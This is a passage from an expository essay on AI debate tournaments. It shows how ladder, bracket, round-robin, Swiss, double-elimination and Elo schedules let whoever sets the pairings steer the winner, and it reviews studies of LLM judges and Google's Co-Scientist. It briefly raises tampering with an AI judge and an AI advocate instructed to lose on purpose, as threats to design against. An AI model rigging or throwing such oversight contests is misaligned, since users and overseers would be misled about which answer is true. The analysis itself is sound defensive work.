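- If A beats B and wins on some list, B cannot win on any shorter list that includes both.

The second guarantee rules out deleting D to help B, but it doesn't protect A from an answer that beats A. With the order B, A, C, D, a framer who deletes B makes C the winner.

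The rule gives little protection if the framer also sets the order. *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (Yang, 2023) gives a quick method for finding an order that makes a favourite win. The framer first places the answers that the favourite beats, then the favourite, and keeps adding any answer that loses to something already placed. If every answer gets placed, the favourite wins. When there are no ties, the method works for exactly the members of the top cycle, the same answers that a framer can make win on a ladder.

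For D, the method gives the order C, D, A, B. D beats C and joins it on the shortlist, while C keeps A off and A keeps B off. D then wins, although all three judges prefer B to D. A wins under five of the twelve orders that can give different results, B under four, C under two and D under one, so the two-stage rule lets the framer choose among as many possible winners as a ladder does. Somebody other than the framer has to set the order, or a rule chosen in advance has to determine it. Horan and Sprumont suggest ranking policies by cost, or proposals by the order in which members submitted them.

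Yang also studied framers who cannot change the order but can add a limited number of answers from a reserve list. Deciding whether this can make the favourite win is NP-complete, even when the favourite comes first. The same problem is easy for a ladder. If the favourite comes last, adding answers never helps, because the last answer wins only if it beats every other answer, and each addition is one more to beat. Removing answers to help a favourite is easy under both rules.

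As with brackets, computational hardness gives little protection when the list is short. A computer can try all 1,024 possible selections from a reserve of ten answers. Yang also proves that a framer who only wants to stop a particular answer from winning can quickly work out whether adding answers would do it.

### Scoring each answer separately

All of these rules assume that judges should compare answers in pairs. A judge could instead score each answer without looking at the others. Scores cannot form a cycle, adding a decoy does not change the other scores, and eight answers need eight judgments instead of 28.

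In a test without debate, scoring mathematical proofs separately worked better than comparing them in pairs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had o3, an OpenAI model, write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems. Human experts marked every proof from 0 to 7. The researchers then had o3 pick the best proof using several methods and checked the experts' mark for each pick.

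The scorer marked each proof five times and took the median. With 16 proofs to choose from, its picks averaged 4.14 points, while a perfect selector would have averaged 4.62. At every list size, the scorer did better than a round robin that counted wins and a knockout with random brackets, although both clearly beat the average proof.

Ma and colleagues say pairwise selection takes much more computation than scoring each proof separately, which is true of a round robin but not of a single knockout. For 16 proofs, separate scoring takes 80 judgments, a round robin takes 120 comparisons, and a single knockout takes 15.

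The scorer could also see a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, which a user with an open question would lack. On a separate set of proofs, o3's marks were off by an average of 0.96 points with these materials and 1.68 without them. Without them, it overrated bad proofs in particular, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 too many. o3 was also significantly worse at choosing among the 16 proofs when it had no marking scheme. The result is therefore good evidence for separate scoring where somebody can write a marking scheme, but much weaker evidence elsewhere.

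Coarse scores bring back the tie-break problem. When o3 only marked proofs as correct or incorrect, its picks averaged 2.48 points, because it had no way to mark an excellent proof above an adequate one. Even a scale from 0 to 7 has only eight marks, so at least two of any nine answers must get the same mark. Averaging the five marks gives finer distinctions than taking the median, and it matched the experts' rankings more closely.

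Near-copies can also benefit from random errors in scoring. If each copy of a false answer has an independent 10% chance of outscoring the true one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies will. Scores are also safe from decoys only if the judge uses the same scale for every list. If the judge saves the top mark for the best answer on the list, an answer's score again depends on what it is compared with.

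### What a score leaves out

The larger loss is that no one argues back. Heckett explains that debate is appealing because the side that is right generally has more and better arguments. If two economists debate, for instance, the one with more supporting historical examples has more freedom in how to respond. A judge who reads each case alone sees the opening argument but not how well it stands up to an informed opponent.

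An opponent might catch errors that the proof scorer missed. The scorer sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods even though their central claims were false, and it often treated fatal errors as small gaps. The advocate for a rival proof would have every reason to attack those claims. Carro and colleagues told their advocates to point out flaws in the opponent's case and to answer criticism of their own, and these debates helped people where a single adviser did not. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) also favours direct opposition, citing earlier studies in which one-on-one debate gave better results than a single adviser or an interactive debate.

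A judge can score the two answers in a two-sided debate separately. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge could mark both debaters correct, both incorrect or one of each, and gave each mark a confidence between 50% and 100%. In one transcript the judge called both debaters incorrect with 70% confidence. On a ladder, one of those two answers would still have advanced to the next debate.

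This format would let a system stop without an answer when nothing on the list is convincing, but the result would still depend partly on the pairings. An answer may look better after a debate with a weak rival than after one with a rival that exposes its weakness. Averaging each answer's scores over all its opponents would remove that advantage, but it would require a debate between every pair of answers.

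### One debate with every advocate

Another way to avoid pairings is to put all the advocates in one debate and ask the judge to choose at the end. Nobody appears to have tested this with a separate advocate for each of three or more answers. The closest evidence comes from systems in which several AI models discuss a problem. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which a judge did better than a majority vote at settling discussions that ended without agreement. The review also warns that relying on one judge makes the result more vulnerable to that judge's biases, including a bias towards answers in certain positions.

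When all the advocates debate together, they still speak in some order. Eight advocates can take their first turns in 40,320 orders. A system could run the debate several times with the speaking order shuffled, which takes more computation but needs no schedule of pairings.

A judge can also follow only so much. If each of eight advocates criticises every rival once, the judge has 56 criticisms to follow before anyone replies. In a shorter debate the advocates have to pick their targets, so some pairs of answers are never properly argued against each other. Seven advocates might all attack the favourite and leave a weak answer unexamined. The advocates would then have some of the power that the framer had on a ladder. Two advocates for near-copies of one answer would also give that answer twice the speaking time.

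The final question put to the judge also matters. Suppose four members of a panel of seven favour A and three favour B. If the framer lists two copies of A and each member votes once, the copies may get two votes each, and B wins with three. A single judge who names only the most probable answer has a similar problem. In the power-cut case, the judge put the storm at 40% and the faulty switch at 35%. If the framer replaces "storm" with "lightning" and "high wind", and the judge gives each 20%, the faulty switch wins. A system that reports all the percentages lets the user add the two storm figures together.

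## Schedules that hold only some of the debates

A full round robin requires too many debates when the list is long, since a thousand answers form 499,500 pairs. A shorter schedule leaves some pairs out, and the choice of which ones may change the winner. If the schedule is drawn at random, the framer doesn't make that choice, but the winner still depends on the order drawn.

### Drawing the order in public

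A public draw can set the order of pairings without adding any debates. The system publishes the list of answers, then waits for a number that nobody involved can control, such as the next result of a national lottery. A published program turns that number into a ladder or a bracket, and anyone can rerun the program to check it.

A fair draw stops the framer from putting a favourite last or pairing the true answer with the one rival that beats it, but either can still happen by chance. If the draw puts the true answer first on a ladder, it is no safer than if a hostile framer had put it there.

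In the four-answer example, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. Two independently drawn ladders produce different winners 69% of the time, and two independently drawn brackets 44% of the time. A second draw is therefore a fairly easy way to find out that the order matters, but the order may still matter even if the two draws agree.

The framer can also get around the draw by abandoning the question and asking it again whenever they dislike the result. D wins only one random ladder in twelve, but a framer who can quietly start again has an 82% chance of getting a win for D within 20 draws. The framer can also list their favourite answer several times in different words. If the judge can't tell good answers from bad, a favourite with three of the ten places on a list wins 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% for one place out of eight. And if the framer can still edit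 the list after the lottery number is out, they can try different edits until the program produces a bracket they like.

### Keeping strong answers apart

Sports organisers often limit the draw with seeds, ranked places that keep the strongest players apart in the early rounds. In a men's professional tennis tournament with 32 players, eight have seeds. The top two cannot meet before the final, the top four before the semi-finals, or any of the eight before the quarter-finals. In *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022) studied how far such rules limit an organiser who knows how every match would end.

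Seeds rule out many brackets without changing the number of debates. With eight answers, two seeds reduce the framer's choice from 315 brackets to 180, and four seeds reduce it to 48. Some strong favourites then cannot win. Suppose the favourite beats every rival except Z, and only Y beats Z. Without seeds, the framer can make the favourite win by pairing Y with Z in the first round. If Y and Z are the top two seeds, they cannot meet before the final, so Z always reaches the final and beats the favourite there or in an earlier round.

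That is close to the worst case for the framer. When there are only two seeds and the favourite is one of them, it can always win some bracket if it is a king (a member of the uncovered set) and beats at least n/2 + 1 of the n answers. Manurangsi and Suksompong also found that if the list is long and upsets happen at random, even rarely, it is likely that every answer can win some bracket, with or without seeds. They conclude that seeds make rigging harder in the worst case but usually leave it possible.

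Somebody also has to choose the seeds. In the four-answer example, a framer who controls only the seeds can guarantee that A wins, even if a public draw decides everything else. The framer seeds A and C, because C is the only answer that beats A. C must then start against B or D, and it loses to both.

Sports tournaments seed players by past results, but the answers to a new question have no past results. A system could seed them by first scoring each answer separately. A true answer that looks unconvincing at first would then be unseeded and might face the top seed in its first debate.

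### Double elimination and Swiss pairing

In double elimination, an answer drops out only after losing twice. Losers from the main bracket move to a second one, and the winner of the second bracket meets the unbeaten winner of the first in the final. If the unbeaten answer loses, the two debate once more. For n answers, this takes either 2n − 2 or 2n − 1 debates.

Swiss pairing, common in chess, eliminates no answers. Each round pairs answers with the same record, and the answer with the best record after log₂ n rounds wins. Eight answers need three rounds of four debates, or twelve in total. Xu and colleagues used a related scheme to add a new AI model to a ranking of M others with about log₂ M comparisons instead of M − 1.

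The table gives the true answer's chance of being chosen from a list of eight, assuming that it has an 80% chance of winning each of its debates, the false answers are evenly matched, and the judge's mistakes are independent even when the same two answers meet again.

| Schedule | Debates | Chance that the true answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder in random order | 7 | 42% |
| Bracket | 7 | 51% |
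| Swiss pairing, three rounds | 12 | 51% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 66% |
| Bracket with the best of three debates | 21 | 72% |
| Round robin | 28 | 65% |

Double elimination does about as well as a round robin and needs half as many debates. Swiss pairing does no better than a bracket, because four answers are unbeaten after the first round, two after the second and one after the third. The winner has therefore won a knockout, and the other five debates only rank the losers. Extra rounds would make the format more like a round robin. Swiss pairing can also help a framer who is unsure of the verdicts, because they can choose the second-round pairings after seeing the first-round results. A fixed rule for pairing answers with equal records would prevent that.

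Double elimination improves accuracy but does not necessarily limit the framer. In the four-answer example, each of the three possible brackets has the same winner under double elimination as under a simple knockout: A wins two and B wins one. The framer makes B win by starting A against C and B against D. C beats A and B beats D, then B beats C. In the losers' bracket, A beats D but loses to C again. B then beats C again in the final and wins without ever meeting A, the only answer that would have beaten it. This takes six debates, as many as a full round robin.

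### A test of the formats without debate

In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Hannah Guan and Yilun Du compared several of these formats using AI-written solutions. Panels of five AI verifiers decided each match by majority vote, without debate.

In one task, GPT-5.2 received the record of a chess game with the last move incomplete and had to name a square to which the piece could legally move. It wrote eight solutions to each of 300 problems, and panels of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, chose among them.

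| Method | Comparisons | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss pairing | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% |

The round robin, which used Copeland's rule, solved 17 more problems than the knockout but took four times as many comparisons. Swiss pairing solved only one more than the knockout, as one would expect if its winner had in effect come through a knockout. The ranking of the formats was less clear elsewhere. In choosing the best chess move, the knockout did slightly better than the other two formats for GPT-5.2 and slightly worse for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

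Guan and Du prefer the knockout because it gets most of the benefit for the fewest comparisons. That is reasonable for someone running millions of comparisons. For a single important question, it might well be worth running all 28, since the knockout failed on about one problem in 18 that the round robin would have solved.

The quality of the judging mattered more than the format. The knockout's score on the first chess task fell from 70.0% to 61.7% when five general judgments of which solution was better replaced the votes on separate aspects. Whoever writes the judging criteria can also influence the winner without changing the draw. Guan and Du added a verifier that preferred attacking moves and gave its vote three times the usual weight. The tournament then chose a check or a capture 36% more often for one model and 42% more often for the other.

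Guan and Du also tried five random brackets for every problem. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% depending on the bracket. They call such differences small compared with those between methods. But the main rival method, which approves or rejects each solution separately, scored 36.6% on this set, the same as the worst bracket.

An average over many problems can also hide changes in individual ones, because a draw that makes one result wrong may make another right. The highest and lowest scores on this set differed by four problems out of 93. We would expect roughly that difference if the draw decided about ten problems, each with an even chance of being right or wrong, although random tie-breaks also contributed.

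The individual verifiers were fairly consistent, with transitive preferences in 89% to 98% of triples. But consistent verifiers can still form an inconsistent majority, so these percentages don't measure how often a different draw could have changed the winner.

### Several correct solutions, or one true answer

Guan and Du say the draw had a small effect mainly because most problems had several correct solutions in the bracket. On the first chess task, a single attempt was right 57% of the time, so on average between four and five of the eight solutions were correct. If an unlucky pairing knocked out one correct solution, another could still win.

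A list of different answers to a question of fact contains the true answer only once. Suppose there are eight answers, the judge's verdicts are fixed, and the true answer, T, beats every rival except R. If R loses to every other answer, it can meet T only in the first round, so T wins a random bracket with probability 6/7. Now suppose instead that R loses only to S, and that T, R and S all beat the other five answers. Whichever two of the three meet first, the third beats the winner. T then wins a random bracket with probability only 1/3, even though it would still beat six of its seven rivals.

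Guan and Du give one example in which the knockout found the only correct solution among eight. With 16 candidates per question, GPT-5.2 wrote at least one correct solution to 28% of the questions in a set from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The knockout still chose a wrong solution on 45% of those questions. On the competition mathematics problems, it did so on less than 3%.

The panel was only slightly less accurate in individual matches on the exam questions, picking the correct solution 78% of the time compared with 83% in mathematics. Part of the explanation is probably that the exam questions had fewer correct solutions in each bracket. Among the failures, Guan and Du found narrow votes that went the wrong way and correct solutions that met a strong rival too early.

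### Letting losers challenge the winner

After a knockout, each answer that never met the winner could have the right to challenge it. The winner of a bracket of eight has already beaten three rivals, so four more debates would test it against all the others, for a total of 11. On a ladder of eight, a winner that entered last has beaten only one rival and may need to face six more, for a total of 13.

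If the verdicts are fixed, this check shows whether the order could have mattered. A winner that survives every challenge is a Condorcet winner and would have won under any order. If any challenge succeeds, the list has no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would have won the original tournament. The system can then hold the remaining debates and use one of the rules for a full round robin. Suppose 6% of lists have no Condorcet winner, as in the earlier rough estimate for AI-written summaries. A list of eight would then need about twelve debates on average to give the user the same final answer as all 28.

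Random mistakes increase the number of debates. If the true answer wins a bracket and has an 80% chance of winning each later debate, it survives all four challenges only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, a mistake causes the system to hold the full round robin.

A simpler rule would let a successful challenger take the winner's place, but the order of challenges would then matter. When D wins the ladder B, A, C, D, both A and B can beat it. If the rule allows only one challenge, whoever picks the challenger decides the final answer. If losers can keep challenging, the contest never ends, because A replaces D, C replaces A, B replaces C, and then A replaces B, which restarts the cycle.

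The committee with a memory, described earlier, suggests a way to stop this. A challenger has to beat the current winner and every other answer that has held the title since the challenges began. If D holds the title first, A ends up with it whatever the order of challenges. If A holds it first, the final answer is C. If B holds it first, the final answer is A, and if C does, it is B. The framer can still choose among A, B and C by deciding which answer wins the ladder, but can no longer make D the final answer.

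### Protecting the result from changed verdicts

Even with a fair draw, somebody could change a verdict, for example by tampering with an AI judge or instructing an advocate to lose. In *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy*, Efremenko, Molter and Zehavi (2025) designed larger knockout trees in which each player starts in several places. They assume that one player, unknown to the organiser, would beat all the others. That player wins from any assignment of starting places, even if somebody changes up to k results on each path from a starting place to the final.

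The idea comes from a method for sending messages over an unreliable line. The sender sees what the receiver got and, when a symbol arrives wrong, sends a signal to delete it and tries again. In the tournament, a changed result plays the part of a wrong symbol, and the extra places in the tree allow later matches to undo the damage. The tree needs at most

⌈1.44 log₂ n⌉ + 3k

rounds. As k grows, the share of results on a path that can be changed without harm approaches one third. (This has nothing to do with the 1/3 limit on what two cooperating advocates can gain in a random bracket.)

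Such a tree is far too large for a short list. For eight answers and one changed result per path, the formula gives eight rounds and up to 255 matches, although some would pair an answer with itself and need no debate. An ordinary bracket in which each debate is held three times and the majority verdict stands takes 21 debates and protects against one changed verdict per pair.

Double elimination takes at most 15 debates and protects a Condorcet winner from one changed verdict, because one loss does not eliminate it. If an answer had to lose k + 1 times before dropping out, a Condorcet winner would survive k changed verdicts. Efremenko and colleagues discuss similar alternatives. They object that repeated matches change the format of the competition and that their version of multiple elimination is cumbersome. These objections matter less when a computer program runs the tournament.

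All these methods protect a Condorcet winner from changed verdicts, but they don't help when the judge honestly and consistently prefers a false answer to the true one.

### Ratings that change after each debate

Some systems keep a running rating for each answer instead of eliminating any. The best-known method is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. If A has rating a and B has rating b, the system expects A to win with probability

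E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

If A wins, its rating rises by K(1 − E), and if it loses, its rating falls by KE. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K = 32, two answers that start at 1,200 move to 1,216 and 1,184 after debating each other once. The number of debates isn't fixed, so the system can stop at any time and pick the highest-rated answer.

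With running ratings, the order can matter even when every pair has debated. In the four-answer example, each answer starts at 1,200, K is 32, and each of the six pairs debates once.

| Order of debates | A's final rating | B's final rating |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–D, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D | 1,214 | 1,217 |
| B–C, B–D, A–C, A–D, C–D, A–B | 1,217 | 1,214 |

The verdicts are the same in both orders, but B finishes first in one and A in the other. An early loss lowers an answer's rating less than a late one, partly because the answer's rating is lower at that point and the system gives it a lower chance of winning. A framer would therefore schedule the favourite's losses early and its wins late. Calculating all the ratings together from the complete results removes this effect, and A and B then tie.

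A framer who also chooses the pairs can influence the result much more. D beats C every time they meet, so ten debates between them would raise D to about 1,310. D would then rank above A and B if they were still at 1,200, even though both would beat D in a debate. Anyone who saw the schedule would notice this, but a user who saw only the final ratings would not.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

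Google's Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses for researchers, is the most prominent working system that combines debates with running ratings. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announced the system's release to individual researchers, describes a "tournament of ideas" for finding the best of what can be thousands of research directions. The published study, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explains how the tournament works.

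Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. The Ranking agent, one part of the system, compares pairs of top-ranked hypotheses through simulated scientific debates of several turns, and lower-ranked pairs through a single comparison. It also decides the winner of each match. This differs considerably from the AI debate that Irving and his co-authors proposed. All parts of the system in the study used Gemini 2.0 models, so no weaker judge ruled on the arguments of stronger advocates.

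The system gives newer and higher-ranked hypotheses priority for matches and is more likely to pair similar hypotheses. Giving newcomers priority makes sense because a good idea that arrives late has had little time to earn points. If K were 32, a newcomer would need at least ten wins to overtake a leader rated 1,500 without debating it. Pairing similar hypotheses concentrates effort on fine distinctions, but the study found that similar hypotheses tend to be close in quality, and cycles are most common in close matches.

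There is still limited evidence that a high rating means a good hypothesis. Across 203 research goals, the best ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as it worked for longer. But those ratings come from Co-Scientist's own verdicts, so the rise only shows that it preferred its later ideas, and experts might not agree.

Human experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three AI models from first to fourth on eleven research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is a narrow lead on a small sample, since random rankings would average 2.5. The study notes that the experts' preferences appeared to agree with the ratings, but that reliable conclusions need further work. The experts also compared whole systems, so their rankings don't test whether a hypothesis rated 1,500 is better than one rated 1,400 in the same tournament.

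The laboratory results are more impressive, though they don't settle this either. The system's top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published. In a search for leukaemia treatments, cancer specialists received 30 top-ranked drug candidates and chose five for testing, and three of those reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. These results show that good hypotheses reached the top of the list, but researchers would also have to test some from the bottom to find out whether the ratings put them there.

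The order of matches could affect the ranking in several ways. An early win changes the ratings and also makes a hypothesis more likely to get further matches and full debates. The system writes new hypotheses by refining and combining the current leaders, so an early result can influence which ideas exist later. However, it keeps the originals, and every new version has to compete. The system also summarises recurring patterns from past debates and adds them to the instructions of all its agents. The Ranking agent therefore carries lessons from earlier matches into later ones. Starting a new copy of a judge for each debate is meant to prevent this.

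The study reports that using a debate instead of a simple comparison made the ranking of high-quality hypotheses more accurate and reduced the bias from the order in which the agent reads the two hypotheses in a match, which is separate from the order of the matches. To measure the effect of match order, Google could run the tournament several times on a fixed set of hypotheses, with different schedules and no feedback between matches.

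Co-Scientist's users can add their own hypotheses to the tournament, supply reviews and choose from a ranked list at the end, rather than receiving only a final answer. So an unlucky schedule that moves a hypothesis from first place to third may do little harm. The schedule matters more near the cut-off, since a specialist who receives the top 30 candidates won't see the one in 31st place.
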